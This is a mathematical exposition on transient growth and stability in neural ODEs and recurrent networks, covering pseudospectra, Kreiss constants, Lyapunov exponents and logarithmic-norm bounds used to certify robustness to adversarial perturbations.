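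Normal matrices have orthogonal eigenvectors, so a perturbation to a stable system with a normal matrix cannot grow before it decays. For other diagonalisable matrices, let the columns of V be the eigenvectors and α the largest real part of an eigenvalue. Growth at time t is at most κ(V)e^{αt}, where κ(V) = ‖V‖·‖V⁻¹‖ is the condition number of V. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) proves the discrete-time version. For [[−1, 100], [0, −2]] with eigenvectors of length 1, κ(V) is about 200, so the bound at t = ln 2 is about 100, four times the true value. The bound does not apply to defective matrices because they have no such V.

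The stronger conditions on A do not exclude transient growth either. The matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −1]] is diagonally stable, with P = diag(1, 2501), and hence also D-stable. Every trajectory of x' = tanh(Ax) therefore converges to the origin. But tanh has slope 1 at zero, so near the origin the network behaves like the linear system to first order. An input at the origin stays there, and the following table shows where a perturbed input is at t = 1:

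| Starting point | First coordinate at t = 1 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.001) | 0.037 | 37 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.35 | 35 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 10 |

Saturation limits the growth of large perturbations because no coordinate can move faster than 1, but the small perturbations that attackers use receive almost the full amplification.

### Pseudospectra and the Kreiss constant

The eigenvalues of matrices near A reveal this growth, even though those of A itself do not. For ε > 0, the ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of eigenvalues of all matrices A + E with ‖E‖ < ε. Ghosh gives an equivalent definition, the set of complex numbers z for which ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ exceeds 1/ε. *Non-normality, optimality and synchronization* (2022) uses the form best suited to computation, in which z belongs to the set if the smallest singular value of zI − A is below ε.

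For a normal matrix, the ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For the non-normal matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −1]], the ε-pseudospectrum is a disc around −1 with radius √(ε(100 + ε)), which is much larger than ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the disc reaches the imaginary axis.

*Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) states how this relates to growth. If the ε-pseudospectrum extends a distance η into the right half-plane, some perturbation must grow at least η/ε-fold at some time. For the example, ε = 0.04 gives a radius of 2.00 and η = 1.00, so growth must reach at least 25. No other ε gives a noticeably better bound. The largest value of η/ε is the Kreiss constant K(A), and the Kreiss matrix theorem bounds the peak from both sides:

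K(A) ≤ max ‖e^{tA}‖ ≤ e·n·K(A),

where the maximum is over all t ≥ 0, e is 2.718… and n is the number of units. The standard reference is Trefethen and Embree's book *Spectra and Pseudospectra* (2005), which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) cites for the corresponding result on matrix powers. In the example the theorem gives 25 ≤ 36.8 ≤ 136.

Ghosh gives the upper bound for matrix powers as n·K, which is too small because it omits the factor e. For J = [[0, 100], [0, 0]], the discrete-time Kreiss constant is about 25, so n·K is about 50, but J itself has norm 100.

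The factor n makes the upper bound weak for large networks. With 100 units, it is 272 times the lower bound. A large Kreiss constant proves that a linear system amplifies some perturbation, but a moderate one does not rule out large amplification. *Pseudospectra of Matrix Pencils for Transient Analysis of Differential-Algebraic Equations* (2016) points out that the lower bound does not show when the growth occurs, which matters for a network that stops at a fixed T.

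| Quantity | Value for [[−1, 100], [0, −1]] | Work for n units |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | −1, −1 | about n³ |
| Exact growth at one time T | 36.8 at T = 1 | about n³ |
| Pseudospectrum on a grid of m points | disc around −1 | up to about m·n³ |
| Kreiss constant | 25 | n⁶ with standard methods |

The last figure comes from *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (Mitchell, 2019), which presents the first algorithms guaranteed to find the constant to any accuracy. For an n × n matrix, a divide-and-conquer variant reduces the running time to order n⁴ on average and n⁵ at worst. For large matrices, Mitchell suggests a faster local optimisation, which may miss the true maximum. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) instead rewrites the constant as a worst-case gain, which control engineers already have software to compute.

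If T is known and the Jacobian A is constant, none of this is necessary. The norm of e^{TA} is exactly the largest factor by which a perturbation can have grown at time T, and computing it takes about as much computation as finding the eigenvalues.

### How a change of 10⁻¹⁹ can break the condition

Pseudospectra also show how far one can trust the eigenvalue condition when the weights are slightly wrong. Let F be the 64×64 matrix with −1 on the diagonal, 2 directly above it and 0 elsewhere. F is triangular, so all its eigenvalues equal −1. Now put a small positive number δ in the bottom-left corner. The characteristic equation becomes

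(λ + 1)⁶⁴ = 2⁶³δ.

The 64 units form a chain in which each connection has weight 2. The new entry, δ, closes the chain into a loop, and the product of the weights around the loop is 2⁶³δ. At δ = 2⁻⁶³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, λ = 0 is an eigenvalue, and any larger δ produces a positive eigenvalue. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the largest eigenvalue is 0.38.

The distance to instability measures this fragility. It is the norm of the smallest matrix E for which A + E has an eigenvalue on or to the right of the imaginary axis. It equals the minimum, over all real ω, of the smallest singular value of A − iωI, which standard methods compute by solving a series of eigenvalue problems of size 2n. For a normal Hurwitz matrix, the distance is the gap between the imaginary axis and the nearest eigenvalue. The matrices −I, [[−1, 100], [0, −1]] and F all have −1 as their only eigenvalue, but the distance is 1 for the first,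 0.01 for the second and about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ for F.

A short distance to instability implies large or long-lasting growth, because the integral of ‖e^{tA}‖ over all t ≥ 0 is at least 1 divided by the distance. For F, a perturbation that adds the same small number to all 64 entries of the state is more than 17,000 times larger at t = 10.

Computers store F exactly, because its entries are all 0, −1 or 2. But most entries of QFQᵀ, which describes the same linear dynamics in rotated coordinates when Q is orthogonal, need rounding. This rounding can move an eigenvalue across the imaginary axis even in double precision, where the errors for numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶, over a thousand times the distance to instability. Single precision has errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Quantisation, which stores weights in very few bits to save memory, has much larger errors, which can reach almost 0.008 with 256 evenly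 spaced levels between −2 and 2.

Small changes to the matrix also matter when the condition is checked by computer. Standard eigenvalue software returns the exact eigenvalues of a slightly different matrix, and the difference is typically around 10⁻¹⁶ times the norm of the original. A computed result that a matrix is Hurwitz is therefore reliable only if the matrix's distance to instability is well above that error.

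Adding 10⁻¹⁸ to the corner of F makes the matrix unstable but changes e^{10F} by less than 10⁻⁸. The original and modified networks therefore give practically identical answers at T = 10, and both amplify some perturbations over 17,000-fold, although only the original meets the eigenvalue condition.

### Measuring growth for each input

In a real network the slopes change along the trajectory, so one matrix exponential is not enough. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent extends the calculation to this case, one input at a time. Kuehn and Wöhrer compute it in three steps:

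1. Follow the trajectory of the input x₀ from time 0 to T.
2. Along it, solve the variational equation in matrix form, Y' = J(t)Y with Y(0) = I, where J(t) is the Jacobian. Y(T) then maps each very small initial perturbation to its final value.
3. Take the largest singular value of Y(T) and set λ(x₀) = (1/T)·ln‖Y(T)‖.

Over time T, the worst small perturbation of x₀ grows by a factor of e^{λT}. In a network with discrete layers, Y(T) is the product of the matrices I + hJ, one for each layer. For the linear system with A = [[−1, 100], [0, −1]], the exponent λ is 3.6 at T = 1 and −0.31 at T = 10, and it approaches the eigenvalue −1 only as T goes to infinity.

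Because the exponent uses the actual Jacobians, it accounts for changing slopes and non-orthogonal eigenvectors. But it describes only infinitesimal perturbations around one input, so it does not bound the effect of a finite-size attack.

Kuehn and Wöhrer computed exponents for two small networks that separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Both used tanh, ran to time T = 10 in Euler steps of 0.1, and were trained on 4,000 points. One network had constant weights, and the right-hand side of its differential equation contained two hidden layers of five units. The other had the form x' = tanh(W(t)x + b(t)), with five 2×2 weight matrices that each acted for two units of time.

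In both networks, the exponent was highest along a narrow ridge that followed the decision boundary, though not perfectly, because the exponent leaves out the final layer. Along the ridge, the constant-weight network expanded perturbations in every direction, while the other network expanded them in one direction and contracted them in another. In the constant-weight network, the largest exponents occurred over short initial time windows, so most of the rapid separation took place early.

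Kuehn and Wöhrer then trained the same networks with a penalty on the average of max(λ, 0.05), with λ computed only over the time from 0 to T₁. Penalising the whole interval had barely moved the boundary, so they chose T₁ = 2 for the constant-weight network and T₁ = 6 for the other. The shorter penalty window removed or blurred the ridge near the centre and widened the band of inputs to which the network assigned a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Both networks still separated the training classes. A short window also saves time, since the computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of T₁.

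The paper concludes that the method improves robustness, but the evidence is indirect. It reports no accuracy under attack, and a wider band of low confidence does not move the boundary further from the data. The wider band may make attacks easier to detect, as the paper suggests.

### When large exponents mark the decision boundary

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that the match between ridge and boundary depends on how one trains the network and where one measures the growth. Their simplest model has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. Let r be the signed distance from the boundary, and let α be the distance between the two centres divided by the variance. An optimally trained network then produces one of these outputs:

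| Output | Formula | Growth of a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a class | 1/(1 + e^{−αr}) | peaks at the boundary, at α/4 |
| Raw score after training with squared error | tanh(αr/2) | peaks at the boundary, at α/2 |
| Raw score after training with cross-entropy | αr | α everywhere |

Kuehn and Wöhrer trained with squared error, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy the raw score has no ridge, so the ridges they describe may not appear in a network trained that way.

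When two of three classes tie at the boundary with probability a each, perturbation growth, measured in the class probabilities, has a local minimum across the boundary if a is below about 0.379 and a local maximum if a is above that. Both cases occurred in a small trained network.

Growth in the hidden state is even harder to interpret, because the final layer may not use it. In one example from Panahi and colleagues, the boundary is the line x₁ = 0 and the hidden state has two coordinates, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). The final layer uses only the first. At x₁ = 1 the hidden state amplifies a perturbation by a factor of 2.04, compared with 1.01 on the boundary, but the coordinate that affects the answer changes by only 0.42 times the perturbation.

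The two-class model also shows why an exponent alone does not measure robustness. To first order, an attacker must move an input by |ℓ|/‖∇ℓ‖ to change its label, where ℓ is the raw score and ∇ℓ is its gradient. With cross-entropy, this estimate is α|r|/α = |r|, which is the true distance to the boundary for any α. With squared error, it is sinh(α|r|)/α, which is more than three times the true distance when α|r| = 3. A low exponent far from the boundary can therefore make an input look safer than it is.

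Panahi and colleagues also propose a training method, but theirs aims to concentrate growth at the boundary, while Kuehn and Wöhrer's aims to suppress it there. They trained a small network on two crescents for 500 epochs (passes through the data), then continued for another 1,000 with or without their penalty. Hidden growth exceeded the growth at the nearest point on the boundary for 19.2% of 4,813 test points without the penalty and 0.12% with it. Accuracy hardly changed.

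This aim is more compatible with classification. If two classes are close together and the network must give them clearly different scores, the score has to change quickly somewhere between them. This rapid change does the least harm midway between the classes, as far as possible from the data on both sides.

### Trained networks develop non-normal weights

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step, provide direct evidence that training favours transient growth. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, Orhan and Pitkow (2019) started some networks from orthogonal weight matrices, which are normal. They measured departure from normality with the Henrici index, the square root of ‖W‖² − Σ|λᵢ|², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. The index is 0 for every normal matrix, but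 after successful training it averaged about 2.7 both for adding two marked numbers in a long sequence and for recognising digits pixel by pixel. By comparison, ‖W‖ is 5 for a 25 × 25 orthogonal matrix, the size used for the digits.

Transient growth helps these networks remember. In a chain where each unit feeds only the next, a signal can grow for about as many steps as there are units before it disappears, which keeps it above the noise. On a task that required copying symbols after a long delay, 46 of 462 runs that started from a chain succeeded, while no run that started from an orthogonal or identity matrix did. The advantage did not carry over to LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) finds visible transient amplification in trained networks. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019),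 in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, build it in to make networks more expressive. Removing transient growth to defend a network against perturbations may therefore reduce its accuracy on tasks that need memory.

Large language models show something similar across their layers, where each block adds a correction to a shared state, as a ResNet layer does. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, averaged over 1,000 text samples. They split each Jacobian into a normal part with the same eigenvalues and a remainder. Adding the remainder back increased the norm of the product of all the Jacobians by several orders of magnitude. In an untrained copy of OLMo, the Jacobians beyond the first few layers were nearly symmetric, so much of the non-normality came from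 training.

The amplification is also selective. In Llama, only about seven of 4,096 directions have much effect on the final state, so an attacker would need to find one of them. Fernando and Guitchounts did not test attacks. These models would fail a discrete version of the eigenvalue condition in any case, because many of the eigenvalues exceed 1 in magnitude. The product of the Jacobians also reflects both growth within each layer and differences between the layers' Jacobians.

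Transient growth can be large even when time steps are small, because it accumulates over many steps. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) shows that the Jacobian of a single step of size h is normal to first order in h, and that all its singular values are close to 1. These properties hold for one step but not necessarily for many. With A = [[−1, 100], [0, −1]] and h = 0.001, no step stretches a perturbation by more than about 5%, yet a thousand steps stretch some perturbations 36.8-fold.

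## Which condition does bound the distance between two trajectories?

A bound on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian limits the distance between two trajectories. The logarithmic norm of a matrix M is the fastest rate at which a vector v can grow at a given instant under v' = Mv, measured in a chosen norm. If this rate is at most δ for DA, whatever slopes the activation function puts into D, then the distance between two trajectories at time T is at most C = e^{δT} times their initial distance. This holds for every T and for perturbations of any size, even if the slopes change over time.

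The formal definition is

μ(M) = lim (‖I + hM‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above.

The matrix I + hM describes one Euler step of small size h, and its norm is the largest factor by which that step can stretch a vector. The logarithmic norm of M is this factor minus 1, divided by h, in the limit as h goes to 0. Unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative. For example, M = −I has norm 1 but logarithmic norm −1, because every vector shrinks at rate 1.

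### From a growth rate to a growth bound

In the Euclidean norm the logarithmic norm has a simple formula. Under v' = Mv, half the rate of change of ‖v‖² is vᵀMv. The antisymmetric part of M contributes nothing to this product, so only the symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) matters, and

μ₂(M) = the largest eigenvalue of ½(M + Mᵀ).

Guglielmi and colleagues derive the growth bound from this formula. The difference v = x − y between two trajectories obeys v' = DAv for some D that the activation function allows. Therefore

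½(‖v‖²)' = vᵀDAv ≤ μ₂(DA)‖v‖² ≤ δ‖v‖².

Dividing by ‖v‖ gives ‖v‖' ≤ δ‖v‖, and integrating from 0 to T gives ‖v(T)‖ ≤ e^{δT}‖v(0)‖. If δ is zero, the dynamics is nonexpansive, meaning the distance between two trajectories never grows. If δ is negative, the distance shrinks exponentially.

The distance bound still holds when the slopes change because every step of the argument uses the same norm, and the bound on the logarithmic norm must hold in that norm for all slopes. The eigenvalue condition does not guarantee that such a norm exists. In the rotating network with alternating slopes, 4v₁² + v₂² stays constant under one setting and v₁² + 4v₂² under the other, but no single norm keeps perturbations from growing under both.

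The bound also holds when the weights change over time, at any speed. If δ(t) is the bound for A(t), then C is the exponential of the integral of δ(t) from 0 to T. Guglielmi and colleagues compute C for a 3×3 matrix with time-dependent entries. With activation slopes between 0.01 and 1, C is 3.48, and with slopes between 0.5 and 1, it falls to 0.87.

### Searching for the worst slopes

To find δ, one has to maximise μ₂(DA) over all admissible D. Guglielmi and colleagues do this for slopes between a positive minimum m and 1. A short calculation shows why they need the minimum. Suppose that unit i has slope 1 and all the others have slope 0, as can happen with ReLU. Only row i of A survives in DA, and the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is

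½(aᵢᵢ + length of row i).

If the row has a non-zero entry off the diagonal, its length exceeds |aᵢᵢ|, so the rate is positive however strongly the unit damps itself. If A is invertible, every pattern of active units is possible, so a ReLU network of the form σ(Ax + b) can be nonexpansive in the Euclidean norm only if A is diagonal. The same holds for tanh, whose slopes come arbitrarily close to this pattern.

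For a positive m, each of the worst slopes is usually either m or 1. Let u be the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, and let z = Au. The eigenvalue is the sum of the terms dᵢuᵢzᵢ, and Guglielmi and colleagues show that a small increase in dᵢ changes it at the rate uᵢzᵢ. If this product is positive, raising dᵢ increases the growth rate, and if it is negative, lowering dᵢ does. A slope strictly between m and 1 can therefore be worst only if uᵢzᵢ happens to be zero.

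Convexity gives the slightly stronger result that there is always a worst D whose diagonal entries are all m or 1. A logarithmic norm is a convex function, as Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2025) recall in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, and a convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner. That still leaves 2ⁿ corners to check, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the 64 units that Guglielmi and colleagues use to classify handwritten digits.

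Their algorithm avoids the enumeration by climbing. For a fixed m, it starts from some D, computes u and z, and moves each slope at the rate uᵢzᵢ until the slope reaches m or 1 or the growth rate stops rising. An outer loop then adjusts m. Its target is m*, the smallest minimum slope for which δ is at most 0, so that the dynamics is nonexpansive. The outer loop uses Newton's method, with bisection as a fallback, and gets the derivative it needs almost for free from u and z. About five iterations suffice on average. For the matrix

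G = [[−2, 1, 2], [−1, −3, 1], [0, 4, −3]],

three Newton steps from m = 0.9 lead to m* = 0.8023. This network is nonexpansive only if its activation function is close to linear, although μ₂(G) itself is −0.21.

Climbing can end at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower estimate of δ, while a certificate needs an upper one. Guglielmi and colleagues give a 3×3 matrix with three local maxima at m = 0.2, where the growth rates are 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. For T = 1, a search that stopped at the lowest would give C = 2.28, when the correct bound is 3.14.

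An upper estimate is available at little cost. Guglielmi and colleagues prove that m* is at most 1 − |μ₂(A)|/‖A‖ when μ₂(A) is negative. A similar argument bounds δ itself. Let c = (1 + m)/2 be the middle of the slope range and write DA = cA + (D − cI)A. The entries of D − cI are at most (1 − m)/2 in size, so

δ ≤ c·μ₂(A) + ½(1 − m)‖A‖.

This needs only one eigenvalue and one norm, and no search that might fail. It can be much too pessimistic, though.

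### The decaying network, worked by hand

Haber and Ruthotto's decaying network, A = [[−2, 2], [0, −2]], is small enough to solve exactly. With slopes d₁ and d₂, the symmetric part of DA is

[[−2d₁, d₁], [d₁, −2d₂]].

Its diagonal entries are negative, so it has no positive eigenvalue exactly when its determinant, d₁(4d₂ − d₁), is at least 0. This requires d₂ ≥ d₁/4, which is hardest to satisfy when d₁ = 1 and d₂ = m, so m* = 0.25.

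With a minimum slope of m = 0.1, the worst-case matrix is [[−2, 1], [1, −0.2]], whose larger eigenvalue is δ = −1.1 + √(0.9² + 1) = 0.245. For T = 1 the growth bound is C = e^{0.245} = 1.28. So although both eigenvalues of A are −2, an attacker could increase the distance between two trajectories by up to 28% if the slopes stayed at their worst values. Without a minimum slope, δ rises to √2 − 1 = 0.414, and C is 1.51 for T = 1 and 63 for T = 10.

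The easily computed estimates are well above these values. Since μ₂(A) = −1 and ‖A‖ = 3.24, the upper bound on m* is 0.69 instead of 0.25. At m = 0.1, the estimate of δ is 0.91 instead of 0.245, which gives C = 2.47.

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, propose a condition that needs no eigenvalues at all. With slopes between m and 1, they require for every unit i that

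2m·aᵢᵢ + Σ(|aᵢⱼ| + |aⱼᵢ|) < −ρ, summing over all j ≠ i,

where ρ is positive. The proof applies Gershgorin's theorem to DA + AᵀD, taking the smallest slope on the diagonal and the largest everywhere else. For the decaying network the condition becomes 2 − 4m < −ρ, so m must exceed 0.5, twice the true threshold.

The condition guarantees that distances shrink, but more slowly than Zakwan and colleagues state. They give the factor as e^{−ρt}, but because DA + AᵀD is twice the symmetric part of DA, the argument supports only e^{−ρt/2}. For example, when x' = −x, the condition holds for any ρ below 2, but distances shrink only like e^{−t}.

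### Measuring the largest coordinate difference

Much of this difficulty disappears in the maximum norm, which takes the size of v to be its largest entry in absolute value. In this norm a condition on A alone is enough:

aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ| ≤ 0 for every row i, summing over all j ≠ i.

If it holds, no non-decreasing activation function lets the largest coordinate difference between two trajectories grow.

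The proof takes a few lines. Let v = x − y, and suppose that at some moment the largest entry in absolute value is vᵢ. Assume that vᵢ is positive, since otherwise one can exchange x and y. No other entry exceeds vᵢ in size, so

vᵢ' = dᵢ(aᵢᵢvᵢ + Σaᵢⱼvⱼ) ≤ dᵢ(aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|)vᵢ ≤ 0.

If several entries tie for the largest, the same inequality holds for each of them, and the maximum cannot rise.

The argument works because D only rescales the rows of A. The slope dᵢ multiplies row i, so it changes the speed of vᵢ but not its direction. The Euclidean norm combines rows with different slopes, which caused the growth. The row condition therefore needs no minimum slope and covers ReLU, tanh, softplus and the logistic function. It also allows weights and biases to change arbitrarily over time, provided the weights meet the condition at every moment.

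The decaying network satisfies the condition, with row sums of −2 + 2 = 0 and −2 + 0 = −2. The largest coordinate difference between two of its trajectories therefore never grows, although the Euclidean distance between them can. For example, with slopes of 1 and 0 and v = (0.4, 1), v' = (1.2, 0), so the smaller coordinate rises towards the larger one and v gets longer while its maximum stays at 1. The rotation matrix [[0, −1], [1, 0]] does not satisfy the condition, because both of its row sums are 1.

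If the largest row sum r is positive and no slope exceeds 1, the same proof gives the bound C = e^{rT}. If r is negative and the slopes are at least m, the bound is e^{mrT}, which is below 1. Davydov and colleagues prove the general version. In the maximum norm, it is enough to check two matrices D, one with every slope at its minimum and one with every slope at its maximum, instead of all 2ⁿ corners.

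The result depends on which side of A the slopes multiply in the Jacobian. For y' = Aσ(y), the equation that y = Ax + b obeys, the Jacobian is AD, so the slopes rescale the columns of A instead of its rows. The natural distance between two trajectories is then the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, and the condition uses column sums in place of row sums.

The row condition is even easier to check for convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. Zakwan and colleagues use the fact that each diagonal entry of a convolution's matrix is the central weight of the filter that maps a channel to itself. The other entries in the row are the remaining filter weights that feed the same channel. With 64 channels and 3×3 filters, a row has at most 576 non-zero entries, and there are only 64 different sums to check, whatever the size of the image.

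### An eigenvalue test that is valid

The row condition treats all units alike, and a change of units can relax it. Choose a positive number ηᵢ for each unit and measure v by the largest |vᵢ|/ηᵢ. The row sums become

aᵢᵢ + Σ(ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|aᵢⱼ|,

and the slopes drop out as before. The numbers ηᵢ are free, so the question is whether some choice makes every sum negative.

Let |A|, the Metzler majorant of A, be the matrix A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. Davydov and colleagues show that a suitable η exists exactly when |A| is Hurwitz, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. If every unit influences every other, directly or through intermediate units, the best η is the positive eigenvector of |A|, and the largest weighted row sum then equals the largest eigenvalue of |A|. For other matrices, some choice of η brings the largest weighted row sum arbitrarily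 close to this eigenvalue.

The eigenvalue condition bounds distances when applied to |A| instead of A. The original matrix [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]] fails this corrected test because its first diagonal entry is positive. The matrix M = [[−1, 3], [0.2, −1]] passes. Its off-diagonal entries are positive, so |M| = M, and the eigenvalues are −0.23 and −1.77. The eigenvector for −0.23 is η = (3.87, 1), and both weighted row sums are −0.23. M fails the plain row condition, however, because its first row sum is 2.

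Converting the weighted-norm bound back to the ordinary largest difference multiplies it by the ratio of the largest ηᵢ to the smallest, so that difference can grow by at most a factor of this ratio times e^{δT}. For M, this gives C = 3.87 at every depth and for every non-decreasing activation function. Using the unweighted maximum norm instead would give e^{2T}, or e²⁰ at T = 10.

For the matrix G, a suitably weighted norm gives a far smaller bound than the Euclidean norm. The largest eigenvalue of |G| is 0.061 and the ratio of the weights is 1.75, so with ReLU and T = 10, the largest coordinate difference grows by a factor of at most 1.75·e^{0.61} ≈ 3.2. In the Euclidean norm, the third row alone makes δ at least ½(−3 + 5) = 1, so the bound is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

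The test ignores the signs of the connections, so it is stricter than diagonal stability. Davydov and colleagues give the example [[−1, −1], [2, −1]], which is diagonally stable because the feedback between the two units is negative. Without the connections' signs, the largest eigenvalue is √2 − 1, which is positive, so the test fails. This gap between the test and diagonal stability grows with the number of units. For 100 units with random connections of 0.1 or −0.1, the largest eigenvalue of |A| is 9.9 minus the damping, so the test requires damping above 9.9. Diagonal dominance already requires this much without weighting, so weighting does not help.

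What the stricter test buys is robustness to changes in the network. Deleting a connection, or a whole unit, can only lower the row sums, so a network that passes still passes after pruning. Diagonal stability also survives the loss of a unit, but not always the loss of a connection. In another example from Davydov and colleagues, the matrix is −I plus the antisymmetric matrix

[[0, −1, 1], [1, 0, 15], [−1, −15, 0]].

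This is a damped antisymmetric design with γ = 1, and it is diagonally stable. Setting the entry −15 to zero gives the matrix an eigenvalue of about 1.2, so the damping no longer stabilizes it.

### The price of each norm

No norm is best for every matrix. For the rotation matrix with slopes d₁ and d₂, the symmetric part of DA has zeros on the diagonal and (d₂ − d₁)/2 off it, so the Euclidean growth rate is |d₁ − d₂|/2. This rate is zero when the slopes are equal, as it should be for a rotation. The maximum norm still gives a rate of up to 1 when the slopes are equal, because a rotation can increase a vector's largest entry, as when it turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41). Weighting the norm cannot bring that upper limit below 1, because the largest eigenvalue of |A| is also 1.

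With damping γ, the matrix becomes [[−γ, −1], [1, −γ]]. In the Euclidean norm it is nonexpansive if γ is at least (1 − m)/(2√m), and in the maximum norm if γ is at least 1:

| Minimum slope m | Damping needed, Euclidean norm | Damping needed, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 1 |

The Euclidean norm suits activation functions that are nearly linear, and the maximum norm suits those that saturate or switch off. The two norms require the same damping at m = 0.17.

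Guglielmi and colleagues make a related observation about matrices of the form [[a₁₁, k], [−k, a₂₂]] with negative diagonal entries. The logarithmic norm of such a matrix is its larger diagonal entry, whatever the value of k, but m* approaches 1 as k grows. We can therefore infer little from μ₂(A) alone about how the network behaves once the slopes differ.

Even in the better norm, the bound can exceed the true growth. In the undamped example where the slopes alternate between 0.25 and 1, the Euclidean rate is 0.375 throughout. Over one circuit, which takes 4π units of time, the bound allows growth by a factor of e^{4.71} ≈ 111, while the worst perturbation grows 16-fold. The rate of 0.375 applies only when v points along a diagonal, and most of the time v points in other directions.

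The matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −1]], which amplifies some perturbations 36.8-fold before they decay, is a more extreme case. With all slopes equal to 1, its symmetric part has the eigenvalue 49, so the plain Euclidean bound at T = 1 is e⁴⁹, about 2 × 10²¹. A perturbation along the worst direction grows at rate 49 only for an instant before it turns away from that direction, but the bound applies that rate over the whole interval.

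A weighted norm removes almost all of this excess. Measure v by √(v₁² + s²v₂²). The connection of 100 then counts as 100/s, the rate falls to 50/s − 1, and translating back costs a factor of s. At T = 1 the bound is s·e^{50/s − 1}. It is smallest at s = 50, where the rate is 0 and the bound is 50. This figure holds only for slopes equal to 1. If they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the second unit may switch off, stop decaying and continue to drive the first. A separate calculation for both cases gives:

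| At T = 1 | All slopes 1 | Any slopes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean bound | e⁴⁹ | e^{49.5} |
| Weighted Euclidean bound | 50 | 92 |
| Plain maximum-norm bound | e⁹⁹ | e⁹⁹ |
| Weighted maximum-norm bound | 100 | 100 |
| Largest actual growth | 36.8 | 63.2 |

The last row uses the Euclidean norm, but the maximum norm gives almost the same figures. The weighted maximum-norm bound of 100 holds for every depth T, and no smaller bound does. If the first unit is on and the second is off, a perturbation that starts as (0, 1) becomes (100(1 − e^{−T}), 1), which approaches (100, 1) as T grows.

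For the Euclidean bound to be sharp, some trajectory must meet the worst slopes at every moment, and the perturbation must also keep pointing in the worst direction. Guglielmi and colleagues write that the first condition is enough, but the example shows that it is not. With a linear activation function, every trajectory has slopes of 1, so the first condition holds, yet the bound is e⁴⁹ and the true value is 36.8.

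### A form that is nonexpansive for every weight matrix

Instead of testing A, one can change the equation. Ruthotto and Haber multiply the activation by −Aᵀ:

x' = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b).

For any non-decreasing σ, this dynamics is nonexpansive in the Euclidean norm whatever A is. Let x and y be two trajectories, and write p = Ax + b and q = Ay + b. Then

½(‖x − y‖²)' = −(x − y)ᵀAᵀ(σ(p) − σ(q)) = −Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)(σ(pᵢ) − σ(qᵢ)) ≤ 0.

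Each product in the sum is at least 0 because σ never decreases, so σ(pᵢ) − σ(qᵢ) cannot have the opposite sign to pᵢ − qᵢ. This step from monotonicity to stability fails for σ(Ax + b). It works here because the same matrix appears on both sides of the activation function, as Aᵀ outside and A inside, so the Jacobian −AᵀDA, where D contains the slopes of σ, is symmetric. A need not be square, and A and b may change with time.

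The growth bound is therefore C = 1 for all depths and doesn't need to be computed. Training can use any standard method, since every choice of weights satisfies the condition. Ruthotto and Haber call these networks parabolic, after the class of differential equations that includes the heat equation. If σ(z) = z and A takes differences between neighbouring pixels, the network smooths an image the same way heat spreads.

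The form restricts what the network can do. Its right-hand side is the negative gradient of the convex function ΣS(pᵢ), where S is an integral of σ, so with constant weights every trajectory moves downhill on this function. The network cannot rotate its state as an antisymmetric design can, and it cannot move two nearby inputs farther apart. The form also does not guarantee that differences between inputs shrink. They stay the same along any direction that A sends to zero, and in every direction if all units are off.

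Guglielmi and colleagues test this form under the name asymODEnet and describe it as antisymmetric, but its Jacobian is symmetric. The form gives a stronger guarantee than σ(Ax + b) with an antisymmetric A, which does not bound the distance between two trajectories.

The proof does not apply to the second-order version, x'' = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b). Ruthotto and Haber claim that for constant weights this equation, started at rest, also has a growth bound independent of T. They bound the energy of one trajectory by that of a linear system and then apply the result to the difference between two trajectories. But the difference solves the same equation only if σ is linear. With a single unit, A = 1, b = 0 and σ = tanh, the equation is x'' = −tanh(x), an oscillator whose period grows with its amplitude. Nearby trajectories with different amplitudes therefore drift out of phase, as in the rotating network,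 so no growth bound holds for all T.

### From the growth bound to a certified radius

A growth bound limits how far the hidden state can move. To guarantee that the label stays the same, a certificate must also account for the layers before and after the differential equation. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, study the usual arrangement, in which one layer maps the input to the initial state x(0), the differential equation evolves this state to x(T), and a final layer maps x(T) to the output.

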